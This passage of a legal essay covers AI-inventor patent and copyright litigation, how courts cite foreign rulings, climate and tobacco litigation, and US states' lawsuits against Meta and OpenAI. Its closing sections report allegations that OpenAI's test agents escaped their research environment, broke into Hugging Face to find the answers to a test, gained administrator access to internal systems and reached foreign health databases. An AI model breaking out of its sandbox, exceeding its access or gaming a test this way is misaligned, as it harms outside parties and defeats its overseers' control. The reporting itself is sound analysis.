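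The harm was mostly to Thaler's own applications and to what the courts could decide. In Britain and Australia he had ruled himself out as the inventor, so the judges never considered how much a human has to contribute, although the case would have given them a real example. Tappin likewise declined to discuss the matter in 2025 because he only had to decide whether the statement was defective.

The German case shows a better approach. Thaler asked there for the ruling he wanted and, as a fallback, to name himself as inventor in words that did not deny his own role. He made both requests in the first appeal, so the court could answer each separately. In Britain he didn't make the fallback request until after the Supreme Court had ruled, and at the EPO he kept adding statements that undermined it. He told the EPO that misrepresenting oneself as an inventor is a crime in many jurisdictions,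 including the United States. Someone who sincerely believes that a machine made the invention can't safely name themselves as inventor without saying so.

Tappin acknowledged that an applicant who had said nothing about the AI would have met no objection. He suggested that a duty to disclose AI-generated inventions might be worth considering, but said that this was not a matter for him. The IPKat describes Thaler as a victim of his own honesty. The practical advice for other applicants is to name a human and say little about the machine, so a campaign meant to make inventors more open about AI may have made them less open.

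### The copyright case: *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Thaler put a similar question to the US Copyright Office. In November 2018 he applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named another of his AI systems, the Creativity Machine, as the author and claimed the copyright as the machine's owner. The Office refused because it registers only works by human authors, a policy it had followed for decades. In February 2022 it rejected his last request to reconsider, and Thaler then sued the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, with Abbott as his lawyer.

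Judge Beryl Howell ruled for the Office in August 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025. The US Copyright Act does not define "author", so the appeals court looked at how the rest of the statute uses the word. Copyright belongs to the author from the start, which requires someone who can own property. It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, can pass to a widow or widower, and takes a signature to transfer. These provisions don't make sense for a machine, and where the statute mentions machines, it treats them as tools. Thaler also argued that the picture was a "work made for hire", which would make him the author as the machine's employer. The court held that this rule also requires a human creator.

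Thaler's concession hurt him here as well. He argued on appeal that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court refused to consider this, since he had told the Copyright Office that the picture had no human author. The judges stressed that their ruling did not prevent people from claiming copyright in works they made with the help of AI. The Supreme Court ended the case on 2 March 2026 by declining to hear it.

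The case made the Office's existing rule binding in federal courts in Washington. A different lawsuit raises the harder question of how much a person must do. The artist Jason Allen sued in Colorado in 2024 after the Office refused to register an image that he says took more than 600 prompts. His case suits that question better than Thaler's because he claims to be the author.

### What the campaign settled and what it left open

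The law is nearly settled that a patent cannot name a machine as the inventor. Courts in several countries have issued binding rulings to that effect, patent offices and courts elsewhere have mostly agreed, and legislatures have left that rule in place. Law firms such as Brooks Kushman advise their clients to plan on that basis. The appeals in Canada, New Zealand, South Korea, China, Brazil and India could still produce an exception, which would matter to owners of machines that invent in that country. It would be less likely to change the law elsewhere, as the quick reversal of Beach's ruling suggests.

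The answer was probably predictable, since patent offices had always assumed that inventors were human and the US statute in particular left little room for doubt. The Project's main achievement was to get a quick, public and reasoned answer using two modest inventions and lawyers who worked for free. Losing in this way can help others by settling the question for them.

Patent offices responded more than legislatures did. The US office published guidance in February 2024 on inventions made with AI's help, and replaced it in November 2025. Both versions apply the rule in *Thaler v. Vidal*, but the campaign was not the only cause of the first, which President Biden had ordered as part of a wider policy on AI. The US office also refuses to honour the filing date of a foreign application that names an AI as the sole inventor, which makes Thaler's approach risky for anyone who wants an American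 patent. China's patent office added a statement that AI cannot be an inventor to its guidance. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency that runs the patent treaty, has collected countries' positions, and a submission to it sets out Germany's DABUS ruling.

These steps all confirmed that inventors must be human. The Australian appeal judges had said that the policy questions needed attention "with some urgency". The British government consulted the public on patents for AI-devised inventions and decided in 2022 to leave the law unchanged. The Project's own account of March 2026 mentions no legislature that has changed its law in response to the cases.

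How much a human must contribute to an invention remains open, and current answers differ. After the British defeat, Abbott predicted in Law360's *AI Can't Be Patent Inventor, Top UK Court Rules* that future disputes would probably concern how much, and what kind of, human contribution an invention requires. US law requires conception, meaning that a person must have formed a definite idea of the complete, working invention. The 2024 guidance used a test of whether the person made a significant contribution, borrowed from disputes between human co-inventors. The 2025 guidance drops that test when only one person worked with the AI, because a machine cannot be a co-inventor.

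Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a stable version of a drug, accepts the first formula it suggests and recognises that the formula is new. In Switzerland, if the chemist also trained the system, the *DABUS* ruling supports naming the chemist as the inventor. In Germany, the patent office would probably accept the chemist as the inventor, but a court might later have to decide whether the chemist's contribution was large enough. In the United States, Intepat thinks, a request this general is closer to a research plan than to conception. If nobody conceived the formula before the AI produced it, there may be no inventor and no valid patent.

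Another campaign like Thaler's is not well suited to answering this question. The German, British and European patent offices do not check whether the named person did the work, so an applicant who names a human and gives no contradictory details will rarely get a ruling. The question is more likely to come up when a competitor accused of infringing a valuable patent tries to have it cancelled. The competitor would demand the chemist's records, including the prompts, and the court would have to rule on evidence that was absent from the DABUS cases.

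## How courts use one another's rulings

When Justice Matthew Palmer of the New Zealand High Court ruled on Thaler's patent application for a container in March 2023, judges in England, Australia and the United States had already ruled on applications naming the same machine as inventor. None of their rulings bound him. How judges treat foreign rulings matters to any coordinated campaign, because courts that consider its victories abroad will also consider its defeats.

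### Borrowing, counting and comfort

Judges use rulings from elsewhere in three ways. The first is to borrow another court's reasoning because they find it convincing. The reasoning could just as well come from a dissenting judge or a textbook, and the court's prestige adds little to it.

Courts count outcomes when they treat the number of courts on one side as a reason in itself to rule the same way. In *United States v. Tinklenberg* (2011), a dispute over the deadline for starting a criminal trial, the US Supreme Court found the wording of a statute unclear and listed six considerations that favoured one reading. One was that all but one of the federal appeals courts had ruled that way.

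Courts cite one another's rulings for comfort when they have already reached an answer from their own law and then mention that other courts agree. This reassures readers, and perhaps the judges, but the argument does not depend on it.

The three uses differ in what happens if a higher court later overturns the foreign ruling. A borrowed argument is as good or bad as it was before, a count of agreeing courts falls by one, and a citation added for comfort can be dropped without changing the result. Judges rarely say which use they are making, so a reader has to look at where the citation comes in the judgment and whether the conclusion would stand without it.

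### What the DABUS judges cited

In the Australian appeal, the lawyers made far more use of foreign law than the judges did. The English Court of Appeal had rejected Thaler's application in September 2021 by two votes to one, and both sides relied on that ruling before the Federal Court of Australia. The Commissioner of Patents cited it to show that patent law had only ever recognised human inventors. Thaler cited Lord Justice Birss's dissent to argue that a person's entitlement to a patent comes from possessing the invention.

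Birss's dissent was less helpful to Thaler than this suggests. He agreed with his two colleagues that only a person can be an inventor. He dissented because he thought Thaler had met the statute's requirements by stating who he believed the inventor was, and that it was not the patent office's role to check.

The five Australian judges analysed their own statute and its history for some 40 paragraphs before mentioning the English result in the second-last paragraph of the judgment. They agreed with "important aspects" of the English reasoning but said their task was to interpret the Australian wording, which differed in material respects. The reference to the English ruling is a comfort citation, because the judges had already decided the appeal.

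Much older English cases did affect the result. The judges quoted an 1835 case in which the court explained that a patent rewards the first inventor's ingenuity as well as the benefit to the public, and an 1819 case in which the court held a patent void if the holder had not made the invention. Australia inherited its patent law from England, so these cases are part of the history of the Australian statute as much as they are foreign law.

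Palmer had more reason to look abroad, because one stated purpose of New Zealand's Patents Act 2013 is to ensure that the country's patent law "takes account of developments in the patent systems of other countries". In his first paragraph he noted that the courts of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States had so far ruled against Thaler, and he later summarised their decisions.

Palmer's survey of foreign decisions in the New Zealand High Court judgment was too selective to serve as a count. It covers three countries and omits both the European appeal board's refusal and the South African patent. For the United States, it describes only the trial court's 2021 ruling, although the federal appeals court had upheld that ruling seven months before Palmer's judgment.

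Palmer then interpreted the Act in the usual way. It defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of an invention and does not state that the deviser must be a person. The section on who may receive a patent, read naturally, suggests a human inventor, and he pointed out that the Australian judges had said the same about very similar wording. New Zealand's drafters had noted in the margin that they took the section from the Australian Act. This comparison was the closest he came to borrowing from another court. He found the rest of the Act "strictly ambivalent" but leaning towards a human inventor, and thought its purposes could support either side.

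Palmer decided the case on the history of the Act. New Zealand's patent statutes had assumed a human inventor since 1860. The older ones used a phrase from English law, "true and first inventor", which judges had extended to people who merely brought an invention into the country. During a reform from 2000 to 2013, officials recommended replacing the phrase because they thought importers no longer deserved patents. Parliament meant the new definition to exclude importers, and Palmer found no sign that it also meant to include machines.

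He added only after this that his reading was consistent with the Australian and English appeal rulings, since the patent laws of those countries "share a common heritage and international influences" with New Zealand's. He did not mention the American ruling again, but he twice mentioned the British government's decision not to widen the definition of an inventor. He used that foreign political decision to support his view that any change was a matter for Parliament.

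The opposing lawyers in New Zealand argued about how comparable and well reasoned the foreign rulings were, not how many there were. The Commissioner's lawyer asked Justice Palmer to pay close attention to the Australian and English decisions because the statutes were so similar. Thaler's lawyer replied that the New Zealand definition was different, and that the Australian appeal judges had reasoned less fully than Justice Beach, whose ruling they had overturned.

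Thaler's South African patent did little to help him in the United States, just as foreign refusals did little to help the patent office in Australia. When he cited the patent to the US appeals court, the judges answered that the South African office had not been interpreting the US Patent Act.

The later rulings also rest mainly on local grounds. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court asked what the Japanese legislature had foreseen, and India's patent office relied on DABUS's lack of legal status. The Swiss ruling is the most likely to have been influenced by another court's. It came a year after Germany's and reached the same result, rejecting DABUS as the inventor but accepting Thaler, and Swiss judges often consult German patent law.

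Written reasons don't completely settle the matter. Palmer found the text and purpose of the Act almost evenly balanced, and its history decided the case mostly because it contained nothing about machines. A judge in that position has to choose which side must prove its point. Palmer might have chosen with less confidence if the Australian and English courts had ruled the other way.

### When agreement is evidence

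Whether courts ought to count one another's rulings is a separate question from whether they do. The best argument for counting comes from a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that an odd number of courts, n, answer the same yes-or-no question, that each has a probability p of being right, and that they decide independently. The probability that the majority is right is

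P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k courts out of n.

If each of nine courts has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time, and this figure approaches 100 per cent as the number of courts grows. If each court has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, however, a majority of nine will be right about 27 per cent of the time, and adding courts lowers the figure further.

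In *On Learning from Others*, Posner and Sunstein (2007) defend Condorcet's theorem as a reason for courts to treat foreign laws and rulings as relevant information. They were answering another law professor, Nicholas Quinn Rosenkranz, who had written about Condorcet's influence on the American founders. They replied that this influence has no bearing on whether the theorem gives today's courts a reason to look abroad, which seems right.

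A more serious difficulty is that the judges were not all answering the same question. Palmer had to decide what New Zealand's Parliament meant in 2013, and the American judges had to decide what Congress meant by "individual". Both could be right even if they disagreed, so the number of courts on each side is poor evidence of what a particular legislature meant.

The argument is much stronger for questions that are the same in every country, such as whether patents on machine-made inventions would speed up drug research. But the judges in Thaler's cases mostly declined to answer those questions. If foreign experience is useful as evidence about policy, it is more useful to legislators deciding whether to change the law than to judges interpreting existing law.

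### How a cascade hides what courts know

The theorem also requires independence, and a court that follows earlier rulings adds little new evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how quickly people start to follow those before them. In their model, people choose between two options one after another. Each person has a private clue that points to the better option with probability p, sees all the earlier choices but not the clues behind them, and tosses a coin when the evidence is balanced.

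The model applies readily to courts if the clue is a court's own reading of the question:

1. The first court follows its own reading.
2. If the second court's reading agrees with the first ruling, it rules the same way. If its reading disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two rulings agree, the third court follows them whatever it thinks itself. The two rulings together outweigh its one reading.
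4. The fourth court knows that the third would have ruled the same way in any case, and so learns nothing from it. It is in exactly the third court's position and does the same, as does every later court.
5. If the first two rulings differ, they cancel out, and the third court starts again as if it were the first.

From the fourth step on, each court rules sensibly given what it knows, but its own reading never becomes public, so a hundred rulings contain no more information than two.

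In the long run, the chance that the courts end up with the right answer is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

With p at 70 per cent, this is 1.19/1.58, or about 75 per cent, which is only slightly better than a single court deciding alone. The first two courts start a cascade 79 per cent of the time, and one has started by the time the seventh court rules in just over 99 per cent of cases. The table compares nine courts of this kind with nine independent ones.

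| With nine courts, each 70 per cent accurate | Independent courts | Courts in a simple cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of them are right | 90% | 75% |
| Chance that all nine agree | 4% | 79% |
| If all nine agree, chance that they are right | over 99.9% | 75% |

Unanimity among independent courts would be nearly conclusive evidence that they were right, but it would be rare unless the question was easy. Even if each court were right 95 per cent of the time, nine independent courts would all be right in only 63 per cent of cases. If nine courts agree on a hard question, an observer should therefore suspect that they followed one another.

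*Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) applies similar reasoning to American appeals courts. In its model, each court has some private information about how the Supreme Court would interpret the law and can also see how other appeals courts have decided similar cases. As rulings accumulate, later courts rely more on them and less on their own information. The paper gives the example of a federal law that six appeals courts had upheld before the Supreme Court found one of its basic provisions unconstitutional.

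They also point out that such a mistake may never be corrected, because the Supreme Court seldom reviews questions on which the lower courts agree. A litigant who has lost in every court so far therefore has reason to keep filing, since even one favorable ruling would make review by a higher court more likely.

Unlike the people in the 1992 model, judges publish their reasons. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares people who see only each other's choices with people who also see each other's private clues. In the second case, the shared evidence keeps growing, and people eventually settle on the right answer. They may still all behave alike, but because the evidence is overwhelming, not because two early choices happened to match.

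Judgments fall somewhere between these cases. Palmer ruled against Thaler, but his reasons show that he found the statute's wording broad enough to include a machine. A later judge with a similar statute can use that finding as evidence in Thaler's favour, whereas the ruling alone would look like one more vote for the majority. A court that merely wrote "we agree with the Australian judges" would not have given later judges this evidence.

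A judge's written reasons are less helpful to other courts when earlier rulings have already swayed the judge. A judge who privately doubts the majority view but defers to it will usually write a confident opinion and leave the doubt out. Dissents are valuable because they put disagreement on record, and so are rulings like Beach's, which went against an English trial ruling from ten months before. Beach's ruling is also evidence that the courts hearing Thaler's cases were not in a full cascade, in which each court follows the earlier rulings whatever its own view.

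### The common ancestry of patent statutes

The DABUS judges could also have agreed without influencing one another, because they were reading texts derived from the same source. If nine people look up a word in copies of the same dictionary, each checks independently, but a misprint would mislead all nine.

Australia's current Act still defines an invention by reference to the English Statute of Monopolies, and New Zealand's Act also refers to it. The British Act of 1977 and the New Zealand Acts of 1953 and 2013 all use the phrase "actual deviser". The New Zealand section on who may receive a patent comes from the Australian one. A campaign that files in England, Australia and New Zealand therefore does not have three fully independent chances of success.

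International treaties are another shared source. Lord Justice Arnold, who was in the English majority, relied on the Paris Convention, the main international agreement on patents and trade marks, which gives inventors the right to be named in the patent. He regarded this as a kind of moral right, which only a person can have. Palmer did not need this point, but he did not discount it. The treaty under which Thaler filed his international application doesn't explicitly require the inventor to be a person, so the treaties did not force the courts to reach this result.

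Common ancestry cannot be the whole explanation. German, Japanese, Swiss and Taiwanese patent law did not grow out of the Statute of Monopolies, and courts there also refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. Legislators in those countries had presumably assumed, like everyone else, that inventors are people. The simplest account is that the question was easy under almost every statute, that the related statutes made it equally easy in the Commonwealth countries, and that courts influenced one another only a little. This account is supported by the harder question of whether Thaler could name himself, which the German court and the European appeal board answered differently on the same words.

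In newer AI cases, a judge in Vienna or Madrid can borrow the Munich court's reasoning on song lyrics directly, because the same EU right of reproduction applies there. The London court's account of how model weights work may interest judges outside Britain, but they have no similar provision on imported articles to apply it to.

### Climate cases that courts abroad cited

The climate change campaign was much more successful with foreign citations than Thaler was, and for a similar reason. Its lawyers asked courts whether governments must cut emissions by more than they had planned.

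The first major victory came in the Netherlands. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, and nearly 900 citizens sued the state. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The trial court relied mainly on the Dutch law of negligence. When the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, it relied instead on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

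The change of basis mattered more abroad than at home, because the Convention binds all 46 current member states of the Council of Europe, while a Dutch rule on negligence is of limited interest to a Belgian or Swiss judge. The Dutch judges also rejected an objection that almost every government can raise, that its emissions are too small a share of the world's to matter. They held that each country must do its part and cannot excuse itself by pointing to others. Urgenda meanwhile set up a network to help organisations bring similar cases elsewhere.

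In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court cited the Dutch ruling when it rejected the same excuse. But it found no breach of the state's duty to protect life and health, although a similar argument had succeeded in the Netherlands. Instead it held that the climate statute allowed so many emissions before 2030 that later cuts would severely restrict the freedom of people who are now young. The court required parliament to set out how emissions would fall after 2030, and within months parliament adopted stricter targets. *Neubauer* therefore reached a similar outcome to *Urgenda* without adopting its legal theory.

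The European Court of Human Rights then considered both the Dutch and German rulings in a case brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, which complained that Switzerland was doing too little to protect them from heat. In April 2024, after surveying climate rulings from several European countries, the court ruled for the association by 16 votes to one on the main point. It held that a state needs to quantify the emissions it will allow, through a carbon budget or in some other way. Switzerland objected that there was no established method for calculating a national budget. The judges answered partly by pointing out that the German court had rejected a similar objection in *Neubauer*. This is borrowing in the full sense, because the judges used the German reasoning to answer an argument the Swiss government had made.

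In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on the climate duties states owe one another and their people. Pacific law students had begun campaigning for the opinion in 2019, and Vanuatu had persuaded the UN General Assembly to request it. The judges held unanimously that states have binding duties to protect the climate, and that neglecting them, for example by subsidising fossil fuels, can be an internationally wrongful act. They relied mainly on treaties and customary international law. National judges can cite the opinion whatever their own constitutions say, because it interprets rules that bind states everywhere, though the opinion itself is not binding.

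Courts cited these wins because they were interpreting the same texts, chiefly the Convention and the Paris Agreement, and relying on the same scientific reports. Commonwealth courts compared their DABUS rulings for the same reason. When courts interpret the same texts, whoever wins the first persuasive judgment has an advantage, as the campaign did in the climate cases.

The climate rulings are also a poor example of independent agreement. Many of the organisations and lawyers worked on several of the cases, chose the countries, and showed each court the earlier victories. The Dutch, German and Strasbourg rulings are good evidence that the argument about small shares is sound, since three sets of judges examined it, but weaker evidence of what a court with no connection to the campaign would decide, because the campaigners started where they expected to win.

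### What early losses cost

In a simple cascade model, where courts weigh earlier rulings against their own reading of a case, early losses are disastrous for a campaign. Suppose each court, left to itself, would rule for the campaign half the time. After one loss, the next court tosses a coin if its own reading is favourable and otherwise rules against the campaign, so the chance of a win falls from 50 to 25 per cent. After two losses in a row, the chance is zero. Real judges defer much less than this, but the model explains why organisers try to put their strongest facts before the first few courts.

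The damage a loss does in other countries depends heavily on its grounds. The American ruling that an "individual" must be human denied Thaler US patents but contributed little to Palmer's reasoning, since New Zealand's definition doesn't use the word. The Australian loss probably hurt him more in New Zealand. If Beach's ruling had survived, Thaler's lawyer could have told Palmer that the section on which New Zealand had modelled its own already allowed a machine as inventor. Instead, the Commissioner's lawyer could cite five appeal judges who had ruled the other way. But Palmer found the legislative history most persuasive, so Thaler might well have lost anyway.

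An overturned ruling no longer counts as an outcome, but judges in other jurisdictions can still borrow from it. Although Beach's judgment had no standing in Australia once it was reversed, Thaler's lawyer could use its argument that "inventor" is a word for any agent that invents, and Palmer accepted that the text was wide enough to allow this reading.

A test case lost on procedure does less harm abroad than one lost on the merits under a law that several countries share. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young Americans sued their government for endangering the climate. A federal appeals court ended the case in 2020 because it thought American courts had no power to order the remedy the plaintiffs wanted. The ruling was about the powers of US federal judges, so it gave a German or Swiss government little to cite. When Norway's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Arctic oil licences that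 December, it considered the European Convention on Human Rights and found no violation. That ruling is much more useful to defendants in other countries bound by the Convention.

A campaign sometimes has to lose in one court before it can take its case to another. The European Court of Human Rights normally hears only people who have tried every remedy at home, so the Swiss association first went through its own country's courts and lost, ending with the Federal Supreme Court in 2020. Six young people from Portugal skipped that step and sued Portugal and 32 other states directly. The court rejected their case on the same day that it ruled for the Swiss women. Houston had needed to lose in Missouri for much the same reason.

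A loss can also lead politicians to confirm the rule the campaign is attacking. After Thaler's first defeat in England, the British government consulted the public and left the law alone, and Palmer then cited the government's decision in a New Zealand case. Thaler had hoped that losing in court would show legislators the need for reform, but this loss led to an official statement that reform was unnecessary.

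The private suits against OpenAI may soon provide a larger test. American states developed their law on defective products largely from a summary that the American Law Institute published in 1965, and their courts regularly read one another's decisions on it. The first appeal court to rule on whether ChatGPT is a product will probably interpret concepts that most other states also use. California is a likely candidate to rule first because it has grouped its cases under one appeal court. If that court rules that ChatGPT is a service, plaintiffs in other states could argue that their own law differs, but they would need to find a relevant difference.

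## Lawsuits by many US states at once

A group of states can change how a company behaves without winning a ruling against it. In most states the attorney general, the government's chief lawyer, is an elected politician who can sue under the state's consumer law without finding an injured client and can ask for a penalty for each violation. A large company can withstand one such suit, but forty may threaten its survival, so it tends to offer all the states money and a promise to change its practices. Attorneys general developed this method in the 1990s in their cases against the tobacco companies.

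### The tobacco agreement of 1998

Smokers had filed more than 800 lawsuits against cigarette makers since 1954, but the companies had not paid any damages. Juries tended to blame the smoker for ignoring the risk. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, avoided this problem by suing for the state's own losses. Mississippi had paid to treat smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and could not be blamed for their decision to smoke. Moore filed in a chancery court, where a judge decides without a jury. Private lawyers paid for the case in return for a share of any money recovered.

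Minnesota, West Virginia and Florida sued the tobacco companies within a year, and about 40 states had done so by the middle of 1997. Florida's legislature had rewritten state law to stop the companies from blaming smokers. Through its suit, Minnesota obtained more than 30 million pages of the companies' files, including evidence that they had known for decades that nicotine was addictive.

In June 1997, in a first attempt at a national deal, the tobacco companies offered $368.5 billion over 25 years and accepted federal regulation in return for protection against class actions and punitive damages. Only Congress could grant that protection, and the Senate dropped the bill a year later. By then Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had settled separately for a total of about $40 billion. The first three had insisted on clauses that raised their payments if a later state got better terms,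 and Minnesota did so after taking its case to trial.

In November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. They promised about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and further payments for as long as they sell cigarettes. They agreed to stop using cartoons, most billboards, public transport advertisements and branded clothing, and to stop paying for cigarettes to appear in films. They closed the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group, and put their documents on public websites. They immediately raised the price of a pack by 45 cents, so smokers paid for much of the settlement.

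Small manufacturers that had not signed the agreement could now undercut those that had. The agreement therefore reduced a state's payments if the signatories lost market share, unless the state passed a model law. That law required every manufacturer outside the agreement to put a sum per cigarette, similar to what the signatories paid, into an escrow account as security against future claims. All 46 states passed it, and more than 40 smaller companies later joined the agreement. The settlement with four companies came to affect the whole industry only because legislatures backed it with statutes.

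### What the tobacco cases left undecided

The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and courts never gave a general answer on whether a state can recover its health costs from a manufacturer. Where courts did rule on it, the states' position looked weak. Iowa's Supreme Court rejected the state's main damages claims in April 1998, seven months before the agreement, but Iowa still received a share worth about $1.7 billion over 25 years. Federal appeals courts soon threw out similar claims by union health funds because the funds' losses were too remote from the companies' conduct.

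The marketing limits were also easier to get by contract than by law. In January 1999 the attorney general of Massachusetts issued rules that went further than the agreement, including a ban on outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The US Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001) because federal law preempted it for cigarettes and it restricted too much lawful speech about cigars and smokeless tobacco. The four companies had already given up nearly all their billboards voluntarily.

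This settlement works well for a campaign to reduce smoking but poorly for one that wants a precedent, because the next industry can contest every legal point again.

### Meta and the safety of children

In October 2023, 33 states filed a joint federal complaint against Meta, and nine other attorneys general sued separately. They accused the company of designing Instagram and Facebook to keep children using them, of telling the public that the platforms were safe, and of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta relied partly on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In October 2024, the judge in the federal case held that Section 230 barred part of the states' case but let the rest go ahead, including claims about what Meta had told the public.

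The dispute went to trial in August 2026. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), from the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, attributes the case to Colorado, New Jersey and Kentucky. Meta settled during the trial, resolving the claims of nearly every state. The blog puts the settlement at $16.7 billion, while Levy, writing for the Associated Press, puts it at $18 billion. Either figure is less than a tenth of what the tobacco companies promised and less than a third of the roughly $60 billion Meta earned in 2025.

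The states gained safety measures on two of the world's largest platforms without waiting through years of appeals. They did not get an equivalent of the tobacco escrow laws, so Meta's rivals pay nothing if they ignore Meta's call to adopt the same measures. New Mexico's separate suit is the better source of law because it produced a verdict and a court order.

### Who has sued OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that eleven days later New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. An investigation of this size often comes before a settlement with all the states involved, but most of the 42 have not sued.

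In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In early August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI on behalf of 15 states, telling it to keep all relevant records and not to punish employees who came forward. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* lists the signatories. Eight states sued on 14 October. Six of them (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska) had signed the letter, and the other two were Arizona and West Virginia.

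Texas has since sued OpenAI and Altman in state court, claiming that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in.

The Canadian province of British Columbia, which has long experience with this kind of case, has also sued. In 2000 it passed a statute that let it recover health costs directly from tobacco companies, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 2005. Other provinces copied the statute, and in 2025 a court approved a C$32.5 billion settlement with three manufacturers. British Columbia used the same approach against opioid makers. Its legislature had written the claim into law, whereas American states mostly had to persuade judges to extend old doctrines.

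By early December 2026, none of these suits had led to a reported ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law. The only significant decision so far returned Florida's case to state court.

### The legal theories

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) is the most complete public statement of the states' case. Four of its ten counts are under the state's consumer statute, and the rest are mostly older judge-made claims such as negligence. The table sets out Florida's main theories, though details differ between states.

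| Theory | What the state has to show |
|---|---|
| Deception | A statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer |
| Unfairness | Substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh |
| Privacy | Collection of data from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent |
| Defective design | A product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or one whose risks outweigh its benefits |
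| Public nuisance | Harm to public health or to rights that the whole community shares |

According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge in the eight October suits is deception, and the second concerns children's data. Montana's data claims rely partly on its own privacy law. The states cite OpenAI's claim that its app was suitable for users aged 12 or 13 and above, and its unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research.

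Deception claims avoid the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product, because consumer statutes cover both goods and services. Florida's defective-design claim raises that dispute, and the state has made its own position harder to defend. Its complaint asserts that ChatGPT is a product but elsewhere describes chatbots as providing "an online service", which OpenAI's lawyers will probably quote.

A deception claim concerns what a company told people, so an AI developer that stopped advertising its safety tests would be harder to sue, though it might be no safer. An unfairness claim also covers conduct that the company described accurately, but it is harder to prove because the state has to weigh the harm to some users against the benefits to all the others.

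Public nuisance traditionally covered problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. States have tried for decades to extend it to dangerous products, with mixed results. Oklahoma's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that public nuisance law did not cover the marketing of opioids and threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. But a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against lead paint manufacturers in 2017. When Miami-Dade County sued gun makers, a Florida court rejected the nuisance claim partly because a manufacturer does not control a gun after selling it. OpenAI is less able to use that argument because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change the model at any time.

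### Which complaints concern frontier safety

Florida filed before the Hugging Face break-in, and most of its complaint is about children, suicide and violence. It also accuses Altman of pushing out GPT-4o without enough safety review, and OpenAI of dissolving its safety teams. In the defective-design count, Florida adds that the company's own leaders believe AI could cause human extinction, and lists this among the risks that outweigh ChatGPT's benefits. This argument is clever but unlikely to carry much weight, because the extinction warnings concern future systems, while a jury in Highlands County would be judging a chatbot already on sale.

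On 28 September Florida went much further and asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, reports the attorney general's view that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology. The June complaint gives this request only a narrow basis. It lists offering a product without adequate safety testing as an unfair practice, but its specific demands concern marketing, warnings and children's data.

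All eight October suits mention the break-in. Most use it as further evidence that OpenAI's assurances were false, but Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. A ruling on that count would address how a company tests a model that no customer has used.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack lasting about two and a half days by hundreds of agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. KQED, citing OpenAI, reports that the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test they were taking.

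California alleges that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases, but the state says the company "deliberately omits or removes these protections" when it trains and tests models internally. The state also says OpenAI overlooked signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It describes other incidents, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases of health information and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems.

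Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This gap may be the strongest evidence of deception. OpenAI might answer that many of the undisclosed incidents were trivial, and the state does not yet know whether they were. The state complains that the company answered its subpoenas with public information and redacted messages. A lawsuit would help because a judge can order a party to hand over evidence and punish it for refusing.

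California also cites recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of models, as a reason for stronger controls. It quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". But it presents self-improvement as a concern, not a separate legal violation, in the part of the complaint that explains the case. Some of the October suits go further and ask the courts to limit such models.

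### What the states are asking for

Florida's demands are mostly conventional. It seeks a declaration that the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida constitutes a public nuisance" and a permanent injunction against "continuing to misrepresent or fail to warn of the risks of ChatGPT". OpenAI would have to get verified parental consent before collecting data from children under 13, and let parents refuse further use of data it already has. Florida also seeks damages, "including treble and punitive damages", and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

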